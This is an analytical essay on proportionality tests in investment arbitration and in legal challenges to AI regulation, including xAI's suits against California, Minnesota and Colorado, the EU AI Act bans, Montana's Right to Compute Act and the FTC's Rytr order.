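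France's ban on cream substitutes protected dairy farmers' incomes, which would probably not count as an essential interest, so La Fleurette would receive compensation without any weighing. Bulut considered using the international defence of necessity instead of proportionality, but rejected it because it requires a state to show that it had no other option.

Rammila illustrates the test with an invented case. A foreign company sells two herbicides, A and A1, which make up most of its investment in a country. Studies find that one ingredient degrades the soil and endangers people and animals at high concentrations but not at low ones. A1 contains very little of it, and several studies confirm that A1 is safe. The government bans the ingredient at any concentration, and an investment worth billions becomes worthless.

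The state pays for everything under the sole effects doctrine, but it pays nothing under the police powers doctrine, even though banning A1 protected nobody. The ban fails Bulut's test because a limit on the concentration would have removed the danger and left A1 on sale.

Rammila does not work out how much the state would then owe. Suppose A accounts for $1.5 billion of the investment and A1 for $0.5 billion.

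| Approach | What the state owes |
|---|---|
| Sole effects doctrine | $2 billion |
| Police powers doctrine | Nothing |
| Bulut's test, with compensation for the whole investment | $2 billion |
| Bulut's test, with compensation only for the avoidable loss | $0.5 billion |

The smaller sum under Bulut's test seems fairer, because the company would have lost A even under a well-designed rule. Bulut and Rammila present the test as a way to avoid all-or-nothing results. It does that only if the arbitrators limit compensation to the avoidable loss. Otherwise the test changes which side wins, but the state still pays everything or nothing.

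The example is also easier than most real cases, because the studies settle whether A1 is safe. Farmers might spray the weaker product several times and leave the same amount of the ingredient in the soil. A limit on concentration would then protect the soil less than a ban, and the arbitrators would have to decide whether the ban's extra protection justified losing A1.

### Objections to balancing

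Critics say that judges who apply proportionality are making policy, so the arguments about elections and expertise that favour the police powers doctrine also count against this test. Nikièma thinks the problem is worse in arbitration than in Strasbourg, because arbitrators are private individuals and many treaties let investors go to them without first trying the local courts.

Arbitrators can answer part of this objection by deferring to the government. In *Goetz v Burundi* (1999), which Rammila quotes, the tribunal said it would not replace the government's view of the public interest with its own unless the government had made a legal, factual or manifest error or abused its power. Deference works well when the dispute is about facts. A tribunal can accept everything a regulator says about a product's dangers and still ask why the regulator banned a version it considered safe. Deferring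 on the fair balance is much harder, because the government has already decided that the benefit justifies the burden, and a tribunal that always accepts that decision is in effect skipping this step of the test.

Justice Scalia mocked the weighing of unlike things in a 1988 case about trade between American states, comparing it to "judging whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". Lost profits and prevented illnesses have no natural common unit. Yet governments compare money with lives whenever they decide how much to spend on safer roads, and extreme cases are easy to judge. Hardly anyone would destroy a billion-dollar business to prevent one mild rash. The objection is strongest when reasonable people disagree about what the benefit is worth, and a tribunal can avoid most of those cases by intervening only when the imbalance is obvious.

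Balancing also makes results hard to predict. In *Sporrong*, the European Commission of Human Rights, which examined claims before they reached the European Court of Human Rights, voted ten to three that there was no violation of the right to property. The Court then found a violation, but eight of the nineteen judges signed a joint dissent on that question. In *Fireman's Fund v Mexico* (2006), the arbitrators listed proportionality as one of several factors, with purpose, effect and good faith, but did not say how to combine them.

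Bonnitcha could not predict the outcome of applying the *Fireman's Fund* approach to the unused mineral rights in *Piero Foresti*. South Africa gave owners one year to convert unused rights but five years for working mines, so a longer deadline was an obvious alternative. But no investment tribunal had yet decided whether a milder alternative showed that a measure was disproportionate. Under *Penn Central*, Bonnitcha could say that the state would probably win, because in *United States v Locke* (1985) the Supreme Court had found no taking when owners lost their mining claims for filing a report one day late. The *Penn Central* factors are as vague as those in *Fireman's Fund*, but American lawyers have decades of decisions from a single supreme court to guide them. A fixed order of steps helps the parties see where they disagree, but it can't replace that kind of precedent.

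Henckels's 2025 criticism of *Eco Oro* is also an objection to balancing. Colombia had banned mining in its páramos, high-altitude wetlands that supply much of the country's water, and Eco Oro lost a large part of its gold concession. The treaty's exception covered measures necessary to protect the environment, and both governments told the tribunal that such measures required no compensation. The arbitrators held that the exception allowed Colombia to impose the ban but did not prevent an investor from claiming compensation for it. In 2024 they awarded no damages because Eco Oro had not proved its loss.

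Henckels argues that two governments that write such an exception have already decided how to balance investment against the environment, and that arbitrators who weigh the two again undo that decision. This is convincing, especially when both governments agree on what they meant. Arbitrators must still compare alternatives when an exception covers only "necessary" measures, because they have to decide whether it applies. Once they find that it does, they have no reason to go on to the fair balance. Most older treaties have no such exception, and Rammila would keep the whole test for those.

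### Where the inquiry starts

The result may also depend on whether arbitrators begin with the burden or with the purpose. Quintero (2024), in *A Case Note on the ICSID Tribunal's Decision in Hydro and Others*, criticises a tribunal that began with the burden. Albanian authorities had investigated the Italian owners of Agonset, a local broadcasting company, for money laundering and seized the company's assets, which shut it down. The arbitrators looked first at what the investors had lost and treated police powers as an exception. They decided that Albania had acted for political reasons and in 2019 awarded about €99.5 million. Albanian courts later convicted several of the investors, but the tribunal refused to revise the award.

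Quintero argues that this order favours investors because it puts the state on the defensive from the start and leads arbitrators to concentrate on the size of the loss instead of the reasons for the measure. Quintero would have them start with police powers and then use proportionality to limit those powers.

Bonnitcha, on the other hand, thought the order made no difference as long as the rule stayed the same. *Saluka* supports this view, because the arbitrators began with the investor's loss and still found no expropriation. But the order often affects who has to prove what. Suppose the arbitrators think a milder measure was exactly as likely to work as to fail. The state loses if they treat police powers as an exception that it must justify, but the investor loses on the same evidence if they presume that the regulation is valid and expect the investor to show that it went too far.

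*Hydro* is a poor example of this effect because Albania would probably have lost either way. A state that shuts down a broadcaster for political reasons is not acting in good faith, so it fails the police powers test before proportionality becomes relevant. The starting point matters more when the purpose is genuine and evidence about the alternatives is scarce, as often happens when officials restrict a new technology.

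## Court challenges to AI and software laws

Between December 2025 and July 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued three American states over AI laws. It accused California of taking its property and forcing it to speak, Minnesota of banning speech, and Colorado of burdening trade between states, among other things. The United States Constitution has no general rule that laws must be proportionate, so a company has to say which right a law violates, and judges choose which test to use based on that right.

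| Claim | What judges mainly ask | What the company gets if it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Taking of property | How much the owner lost, and whether it should have expected the loss | Usually money |
| Restriction of speech | How important the aim is, and whether the law restricts more speech than it needs to | The state cannot enforce the law |
| Burden on interstate commerce | Whether the burden clearly exceeds the local benefits | The state cannot enforce the law |

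A takings claim suits a company that has lost a valuable asset to a well-designed law. If the law costs little to obey but does little good, a free speech claim is more promising, because the government has to defend its reasons for the law.

### Why AI companies rely on trade secrets

LawAI, a research institute, explains that a trade secret is information that is valuable because a company has kept it from its competitors. AI developers use trade secrets to protect things that patents and copyright cover badly. To get a patent, a company has to publish its invention, and the protection ends after about twenty years. Copyright protects writing or code, but not the fact that a developer trained its model on a particular archive. A trade secret needs no registration and can last indefinitely, but a rival who works it out independently may use it, and the protection ends permanently once the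 secret is public.

xAI's *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) claims that the sources of the company's training data, the size of its datasets and its methods for cleaning them are secrets. Its example is legal data. Most developers would think of using the courts' own websites, but one that also used a less obvious collection could have a better model, and rivals who learned of the collection would get it too. xAI makes its staff sign confidentiality agreements and gives them access only to the datasets they need. The argument for secrecy is plausible for an unusual source but weaker for a dataset's rough size, which would help a rival much less.

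### Monsanto and Reilly

Pesticide makers must give the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data before they can sell a product. Monsanto, which had spent more than $23 million on such data, objected when Congress let the agency publish it and use it to assess competitors' products. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment. Whether the government had taken them depended on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted them.

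| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No taking |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | The agency would keep designated trade secrets confidential | Publishing or using them against that promise could be a taking |
| After 30 September 1978 | The agency could publish the data, and could use it for competitors after a period | No taking |

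Monsanto's financial loss might have been identical in all three periods. The Court decided whether there had been a taking by looking at the company's reasonable expectations, one of the *Penn Central* factors, which it thought strong enough to settle the question without the others. It also refused to block the programme, because Monsanto could claim compensation from the United States for whatever the agency had taken.

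In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give state officials a list of each brand's ingredients in order of quantity, which the state could publish. In *Philip Morris v Reilly* (2002), two judges of the federal appeals court in Boston struck down the law for different reasons. Judge Juan Torruella weighed the *Penn Central* factors. He found that the companies had long relied on the state's own protection of trade secrets and that publication would destroy very valuable recipes, and he doubted that complete lists would do much for public health. Judge Bruce Selya thought this weighing was unnecessary because a law that destroys a trade secret takes it outright.

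Under Torruella's reasoning, a court could uphold a later law if the state had better evidence or asked for less information, such as a list of only the harmful ingredients. Selya's reasoning is closer to the sole effects doctrine and to *Lucas*.

Massachusetts had argued that the companies accepted disclosure in return for permission to sell cigarettes, as Monsanto had accepted it in return for permission to sell pesticides. Torruella rejected the comparison. The Supreme Court later limited this kind of argument too, in *Horne v Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about farmers who had to hand over part of their raisin crop. The Court reasoned that selling an ordinary product is not a special favour from the government, and Chief Justice Roberts wrote that raisins "are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack". A state could therefore more easily defend compulsory disclosure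 for models that help people make weapons than for every chatbot.

### xAI's property claim against California

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers any generative AI system available to Californians and released since the start of 2022. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the system's training data on its website. The law lists twelve topics, including the datasets' sources or owners, their size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, how the developer cleaned them, and when it collected them. Developers may give ranges for size. The law exempts a few systems, such as those that only operate aircraft, but LawAI notes that the law has no exception for trade secrets.

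AB 2013 requires disclosure and does not restrict what a model can do or who may use it. Safety laws often require disclosure too, so a company could bring the same claims against them.

xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and made two arguments about property. The first was that California would take its secrets outright, whatever the state's reasons. For this it relied on *Cedar Point Nursery v Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California took farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land. The farmers lost the right to keep people out, and xAI argued that the right to keep people out is all there is to a trade secret. Its second argument, based on *Penn Central*, *Monsanto* and *Reilly*, was that the law upset its reasonable expectations.

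*Monsanto* helps xAI more with its early models than with its later ones. The company started developing AI in the spring of 2023 and released Grok-1 that November and Grok-2 in August 2024, a month before the governor signed AB 2013. In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) thinks the law's retroactive reach could strengthen xAI's claim. By the time Grok-3 and Grok-4 came out in 2025, xAI knew what California would require. Even for the early models, its position is weaker than Monsanto's was between 1972 and 1978, because nobody had promised xAI that the state would never ask about its data. *Reilly* would help xAI here, because Torruella treated a state's general protection of trade secrets as enough without such a promise, but a decision from Boston does not bind courts in California.

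On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal of the federal district court in Los Angeles denied xAI a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement against the company while the case continued. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that he found the takings claim unlikely to succeed as presented because xAI had described its secrets too generally. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing the company's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the AI industry.

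Courts can let a party file sensitive details under seal, so xAI could have named a particular dataset and explained how even a summary would expose its secrets, without making them public. xAI had also made its claim harder to support by posting, as a precaution, a short disclosure that by its own account revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic had posted general disclosures too. If California accepts documents like these, the law takes nothing from xAI. xAI answered that the state might demand more, which is possible because neither the law nor the attorney general has specified how detailed a summary must be.

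xAI also wanted the court to block the law, a remedy that takings claims rarely bring, as Monsanto found. It argued that California offers no way to obtain compensation and so cannot enforce the law against it at all.

A law can avoid most of this dispute simply by letting developers remove trade secrets from what they publish. SB 53, another Californian law on AI transparency, does this. Sokhansanj calls such provisions a "safety valve" but accepts that they may make the disclosures less informative. A developer that decides for itself what counts as secret may remove details that outside researchers need.

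### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

The First Amendment says that Congress shall make no law "abridging the freedom of speech", and the same rule now applies to the states. Judges use two main levels of review, strict and intermediate scrutiny, and usually choose between them by asking whether the law depends on what people say. A ban on political posters is content-based because an official has to read the poster to know whether it is illegal, while a ban on all posters over two metres high is content-neutral.

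Content-based laws normally face strict scrutiny. The government must show that it has a compelling aim and that the law is narrowly tailored to it, meaning that no less restrictive measure would work. In *Brown v Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to children. The state's studies found at best a correlation between violent games and aggression, the law left equally violent cartoons and books alone, and the industry's own age ratings already did much to keep children from buying such games.

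Content-neutral laws face intermediate scrutiny. Such a law must serve an important aim unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not restrict substantially more speech than that aim requires. It doesn't have to be the mildest option, so it can survive even if a slightly milder law would have worked almost as well.

Both tests resemble the first three steps of proportionality, but neither has a separate fair-balance step. So a law that passes strict scrutiny is valid in principle even if it silences many people for a modest gain in safety. But judges do consider some of this earlier, when they decide whether the aim is compelling or the restriction is broader than necessary.

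### The speech claim against AB 2013

A law can violate the First Amendment by forcing people to speak as well as by silencing them. xAI argued that strict scrutiny applied because California was dictating what it had to publish. But courts are more lenient toward laws that regulate commercial speech, such as advertising and product information. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of Bernal's reasoning. He decided that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. He therefore applied a form of intermediate scrutiny from *Central Hudson* (1980). He also considered an even more lenient test for factual, uncontroversial disclosures, from *Zauderer* (1985), but noted that the Supreme Court has seldom used it outside cases about misleading advertisements.

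xAI also challenged the law's purpose. It said that California wanted to influence Grok's political views by exposing data with supposed "biases". Bernal replied that this language came from a trade union federation that had supported the bill, not from any legislator or from the law itself. The Supreme Court was similarly cautious about individual legislators' motives in *O'Brien* and *Brnovich*, and the federation did not even have a vote.

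xAI argued that the law does consumers no good because they care how a model performs, not what went into it. Bernal thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. Someone choosing a model for medical questions, for example, might want to know whether the developer had trained it on medical data. This is a fair answer to xAI's broadest claim, but the interest of a few consumers doesn't show that all twelve disclosures are needed. Bernal seems to have recognised this, since he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning under *Central Hudson*, though not a likelihood, and that evidence might yet show that the summaries were of limited use or that the law went further than necessary. He also provisionally rejected xAI's argument that terms such as "dataset" were too vague, noting that the company used the word without difficulty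 in its own complaint.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November. Bernal has paused his own proceedings in the meantime, and developers still have to publish their summaries.

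Forrest's question points to the weakest part of California's case. If a state can compel disclosure of any fact that might interest a buyer, it could make developers publish almost anything. On the other side, the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that large companies control nearly all the information about how their systems work, and that judges should review laws requiring accurate product information leniently as long as the burden is not undue. Much of consumer law depends on that principle. Sokhansanj warns that xAI's arguments, if courts accepted them, would threaten SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and disclosure rules in finance, health and the environment.

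The judges do not have to accept or reject the whole law. In another case in November, the Ninth Circuit let California make companies report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The judges could split AB 2013 in a similar way. There is a strong case for telling buyers whether a dataset contains personal information, but a developer's methods for cleaning data would more obviously interest its rivals.

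### TikTok v Garland

In April 2024 Congress required ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American operation by 19 January 2025. If it didn't, American companies could no longer distribute or host TikTok, which had about 170 million users in the United States. TikTok and some of its users argued that the law violated their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok v Garland*, two days before the deadline.

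The government gave two reasons for the law: China could use TikTok to collect data on Americans, and it could secretly manipulate what they saw. The second reason is hard to call content-neutral because it concerns the videos themselves, so the Court relied on the first. It found that Congress would have passed the law to protect Americans' data even without concern about manipulation, which resembles the approach to mixed motives in *Mt. Healthy*. It then applied intermediate scrutiny, assuming that the law restricted speech.

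Protecting the data of 170 million people was an important aim. There was evidence that TikTok collected a great deal of information, including users' phone contacts if they allowed it, and that Chinese law could compel ByteDance to hand data over. TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the app this way. The Court deferred to the government's prediction and did not require proof that China had already done so.

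TikTok suggested milder options, such as rules on data sharing and an agreement that would let American officials monitor the app. The government had negotiated such an agreement for years and had concluded that it could not verify ByteDance's compliance. That was enough under intermediate scrutiny, which required the government to show only that its aim would be harder to achieve without the law. TikTok also complained that other companies collect similar data. The UK Supreme Court had accepted a similar argument from Bank Mellat, but the American judges thought that TikTok's size and Chinese ownership justified treating it differently.

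The Supreme Court gave little attention to the burden on TikTok's 170 million users. It acknowledged that burden when it assumed that the First Amendment applied, but it never asked whether the gain in security was worth the loss of the app. Under a proportionality test, the justices would have had to answer that question. The choice of level of scrutiny may have mattered less, since the federal appeals court in Washington had assumed that strict scrutiny applied and still upheld the law.

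TikTok also argued in the appeals court that the law took its property by leaving its American business with no value, as in *Lucas*. The judges disagreed, because ByteDance could sell the business and keep the money. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, since an owner that everyone knows must sell by a fixed date will not get a good price. TikTok did not take this claim to the Supreme Court, which considered only speech. In January 2026 ByteDance passed control of the American business to a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors and kept just under a fifth of it.

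*TikTok* would greatly help a government that wanted to restrict a foreign-owned AI model, especially if the model stores its users' conversations abroad. It would help less if the government objected to the model's answers, because that reason is based on content. The justices also warned that their analysis was narrow and that they had to take care with new technologies.

### Burdens on interstate commerce

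The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred from this that states may not obstruct that trade even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, a rule known as the dormant Commerce Clause. State laws that favour local businesses over out-of-state ones are nearly always invalid. Judges review neutral laws under the test from *Pike v Bruce Church* (1970), which forbids a burden on interstate commerce that is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits".

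In *Pike*, Arizona ordered a grower to pack its melons inside the state. The company had been packing them in California, 31 miles away, and would have had to build a $200,000 packing plant to comply. Arizona mainly wanted the state's name on high-quality fruit, and the Court held that this benefit was far too small to justify the expense. Judges do weigh burden against benefit here, but the word "clearly" in the test favours the state. The burden must also be on interstate trade, so a company's own losses are not enough.

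*National Pork Producers Council v Ross* (2023) made such claims harder to win. California voters had banned the sale of pork from pigs whose mothers lived in very small pens. Almost all pork sold in the state comes from elsewhere, and producers estimated that compliance would raise their costs by 9.2%. They first argued that a state may not in practice control how farmers in other states raise their animals. All nine justices rejected this rule as too broad. The producers also lost under *Pike*, by five votes to four.

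The producers lost their *Pike* claim even though a majority of justices agreed with them on each of its two points. Five justices thought the producers had described a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and six thought judges could still weigh such burdens against local benefits. But Justice Amy Coney Barrett, one of the five, thought no judge could weigh money against the humane treatment of animals. Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan accepted the weighing but saw no substantial burden. These three and the two justices who rejected both points formed the majority against the producers.

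Opponents of state AI laws argue much as the pork producers did. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, contends that proposals in California and New York impose costs outside those states that "far outweigh local benefits", and that small developers can't easily keep their products out of a single state. The second point may well be true, but the pork producers also said they could not run separate supply chains for California. An AI company would do better to challenge a law whose benefits can be measured in dollars. Suppose a state makes developers everywhere spend $500 million a year to prevent $1 million of fraud among its residents. Barrett's objection would not apply, because both the costs and the benefits are in dollars. If the law cost $2 million instead, it would probably survive, because the burden would exceed the benefit but not clearly enough.

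Laws that directly control sales in other states are still vulnerable. *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), by the industry group American Innovators Network, cites a 2025 decision by the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for part of the Midwest, that struck down Minnesota's limits on the prices drug makers charged wholesalers outside the state.

Colorado's AI Act looked likely to produce the first important ruling on an AI law. The Act prohibited "algorithmic discrimination", meaning automated decisions that unlawfully disadvantage a protected group. xAI sued in April 2026. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, xAI objected that the Act applied to any system that affected even one Coloradan. Its speech claim was that it would have to retrain or constrain Grok to match the state's view of fairness.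 The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, relying on the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

The court suspended enforcement of the Act at the end of April at both sides' request (HR Dive, 2026), and by July Colorado had repealed it, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The lawsuit may have influenced the legislature, but no judge decided whether the Act burdened interstate commerce too much, so the case gives other states no guidance on how *Pike* applies to AI.

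### Rulings on temporary relief

The Supreme Court decided in *TikTok* that the law was constitutional, whereas Bernal decided only in his March order that xAI had not yet shown that it should be protected from AB 2013, a law it might still defeat. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that Bernal was not approving AB 2013.

A company seeking a preliminary injunction must show that it will probably win, that without the injunction it will suffer harm that money can't repair, that this harm outweighs the harm to the state, and that the injunction would serve the public interest. The last two requirements make the court weigh burdens against benefits, even when the test for the underlying right does not. A court can therefore deny an injunction on a speech claim because of this weighing, even if the weighing would play no part at trial.

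A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 forbids companies to let users "nudify" people, which means creating realistic images of intimate body parts that the original photo did not show. The penalty is up to $500,000. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing xAI's complaint, that liability is strict, so a company can be liable even if it neither knew of the image nor intended it. xAI says it already forbids such images and has sued users who get round its filters.

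On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that he relied mainly on xAI's delay, as the company sued nearly three months after the governor signed the law and a few days before it took effect. Frank also found no irreparable harm and thought the balance tipped "steeply" in the state's favour. He did not discuss whether the law violated the First Amendment. On 2 October the Eighth Circuit suspended the law while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) reports that the order was a single sentence with no reasons.

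The October order leaves open whether states can ban nudification tools. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that Minnesota told the court it was trying to stop a "staggering" amount of child sexual abuse material, and few aims are more compelling. The law's strict liability is harder to defend. No filter stops every attempt, so a developer that wants to be certain of avoiding the penalty may have to remove the ability to edit photos of people, even for harmless purposes. A duty to take reasonable precautions would restrict less speech, and the state would have to show why that duty was not enough. Minnesota could reply that companies have argued for years about what is reasonable while the images spread, and that only the certainty of a penalty makes them fix their tools. Frank did not weigh these arguments in September,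 and the Eighth Circuit did not indicate whether it had.

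## What regulators and auditors are told to examine

Most AI restrictions never reach a court. In practice, the officials who write and enforce the rules judge them, as do the auditors who check on developers. Depending on the text they work from, they judge a restriction by its purpose, by the burden it imposes, or by both.

### The bans in the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, bans certain uses of AI. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the bans have applied since 2 February 2025 and that authorities must assess each case individually. There are now ten bans, according to the guide *EU AI Act prohibited practices*. The EU added two of them in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. These two cover child sexual abuse material and sexual images of people who have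 not consented, and apply from December 2026. Breaking a ban can cost a company €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The first ban, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, covers subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques used "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. Either the objective or the effect is enough. A company that designed a chatbot to frighten elderly people into buying insurance would have the objective. A company that trained a chatbot to sell as much insurance as possible would produce the effect if the chatbot learned to frighten them, even if nobody had planned it.

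A bad objective alone does not break the law, because the practice must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to do so. EU competition law is stricter. It bans agreements whose "object or effect" is to restrict competition, and if restricting competition is the object, officials don't have to prove that the agreement affected the market.

"Effect" here means what the AI does to the public. Article 5 gives no role to what the ban costs the developer. *Chapter II*, another guide to the Act, explains that no assessment, documentation or consent can make a banned practice lawful. A company can't escape the ban by showing that the ban would ruin its business, just as the investor in *European Media Ventures* could not rely on its own ruin.

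Other bans in the same article work differently.

| Practice | What decides whether the ban applies |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people | The objective or the effect, plus actual or likely significant harm |
| Building facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately | The act itself |
| Inferring people's emotions at work or in education | The act itself, unless the purpose is medical or concerns safety |
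| Live facial recognition by police in public places | A staged test |

Police may use live facial recognition only for listed aims, such as finding a kidnapped person, and only where it is strictly necessary. They must consider how serious, likely and widespread the harm would be without it, and how using it would affect the rights of everyone concerned, including the people whose faces the cameras scan.

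### The EU's duty to act proportionately

The EU's own measures must be justified by both their purpose and the burden they impose. Under Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, EU action "shall not exceed what is necessary to achieve the objectives of the Treaties".

European judges apply the requirement of proportionality leniently to legislation. In *Fedesa* (1990), makers of veterinary medicines challenged a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals. The Court of Justice accepted that the ban had to be proportionate, but said it would strike down a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate". It also held that protecting health could justify even substantial losses for some traders. The court would probably show the same deference if a developer challenged one of the AI Act's bans.

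A developer would have more to argue about if officials acted against its model alone. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to restrict, withdraw or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". This power is the nearest European counterpart to the American order against Fable 5. A provider could reply to such a request that a better filter would have been enough.

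The European Commission must also assess every year whether to change the list of bans, and it has adopted its first report. In *Sporrong*, Sweden lost largely because its law provided no such review.

### Montana's right to compute

Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in April 2025, protects people burdened by government restrictions on computing. The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*, which supports such laws, calls it the first in the world. The current official text, Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), requires government measures that restrict people's ability to own or use computational resources for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

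Montana extends strict scrutiny, a test American judges use in speech cases, to restrictions on computing. The owner of the computing resources does not have to prove a large loss, and the burden matters only in comparing the restriction with a milder one.

An earlier draft of Montana's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) accepted only compelling interests "in public health or safety". The final version omits those words, so the state can also rely on other aims. BillTrack50, a website that tracks legislation, gives the examples of preventing fraud and protecting minors from harmful synthetic content.

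The word "demonstrably" could make it harder for a regulator to prevent something that has never happened. The Supreme Court deferred to the government's prediction about TikTok, but a Montana agency that wanted to limit a model because it might help someone make a virus could not count on the same deference. Supporters would answer that governments ought to have evidence before they restrict people's property. That is reasonable for ordinary risks but harder to defend when the first evidence could be an epidemic.

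The act is weaker than it sounds. It is an ordinary statute, so Montana's legislature can override it with a later one. It mainly constrains agencies and local governments. It doesn't bind the federal government, whose June order would have switched off Fable 5 in Montana as everywhere else. It doesn't bind developers either, so Montanans can't rely on it when a model refuses their requests. Legislators in New Hampshire and Ohio have proposed similar protections. New Hampshire's proposal was a constitutional amendment, which would constrain the legislature too.

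### The executive order against state AI laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at state AI laws. Baker Botts' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* quotes the order's stated policy, which is to sustain American dominance in AI through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), states that differing state laws make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. It also states that some laws force developers to build ideological bias into their models, and that some reach beyond the state's borders.

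Fenwick's *White House Executive Order Creates National AI Policy, Overriding States* reports that the order directs the Commerce Department to identify problematic state laws and set conditions for certain broadband funds, so states with onerous AI laws may lose funding.

"Minimally burdensome" may mean the lightest rule that still achieves a given level of safety, which is the third step of proportionality, or simply the lightest rule, in which case the best rule is none at all. The order does not settle which meaning applies, because it directs officials to look for onerous laws without requiring them to estimate what those laws prevent. A law that costs developers $10 million and prevents $1 billion of fraud could end up on the same list as a useless one.

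Purpose does matter in one part of the order. Moore & Van Allen's *President Trump Takes Aim at State Artificial Intelligence Regulation with Limited Exceptions* lists the subjects the administration would leave to the states: child safety, most rules on data centres, and the states' own purchase and use of AI. These exceptions limit what the administration may ask Congress to override. A child safety law qualifies because of its subject, no matter how much it costs, as under the police powers doctrine. Sorting laws by subject also raises the problem Scalia identified in *Lucas*, because a state can often describe the same law in more than one way. Minnesota could present its ban on nudification tools as a measure to protect children, while xAI might call it a general limit on image editing.

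An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress could, but DLA Piper's *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation* (2025) reports that earlier attempts met criticism from both parties and resistance from some governors. The White House later published its own proposal to override state AI laws. As of July 2026, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, listed the proposal as not enacted.

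### Rytr and the burden on innovation

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has cancelled a restriction on Rytr, a company that sells an AI writing tool, because the restriction burdened innovation. The tool could generate customer reviews. In 2024 the FTC alleged that these reviews contained specific details users had not supplied, and that some subscribers had produced hundreds or thousands of them. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service that generates reviews. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC, in its AI Action Plan, to review past orders for undue burdens on AI. Rytr's order was the first the FTC set aside under the plan, on 22 December, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*.

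The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* concludes that the ban "unduly burdens AI innovation". The commissioners reasoned that the complaint described no violation of the law, because it did not allege that anyone had published a false review or that Rytr knew of one. In their view, a ban without a violation gave consumers no benefit and was therefore an undue burden. The size of the burden mattered little to this conclusion, and the commissioners gave no figure for Rytr's losses and named no product that the ban had prevented.

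A restriction with no benefit should fail any staged test, even if it imposes very little burden. But the inference from "no violation" to "no benefit" is weak. If the FTC lacked the legal power to ban a review generator, that was a good reason to cancel the order, but the order might still have reduced the number of fake reviews consumers saw.

The statute contains its own staged test. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The commissioners found that the complaint failed the injury and benefits parts of the test. They noted that an honest customer might use the tool for a first draft.

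No commissioner dissented when the FTC set aside the Rytr order in 2025. Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation* points out that only two of the commission's usual five members were in office, both Republicans. Rytr also agreed to the change. The dissents had come in 2024, from commissioners who opposed the original case. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, now the chairman, wrote that the case against Rytr would equally condemn the makers of pencils, printers and any other tool that someone might use for a false advertisement. His argument is strong for a general writing assistant but weaker for a feature dedicated to reviews, which, unlike a pencil, invents a customer's experience.

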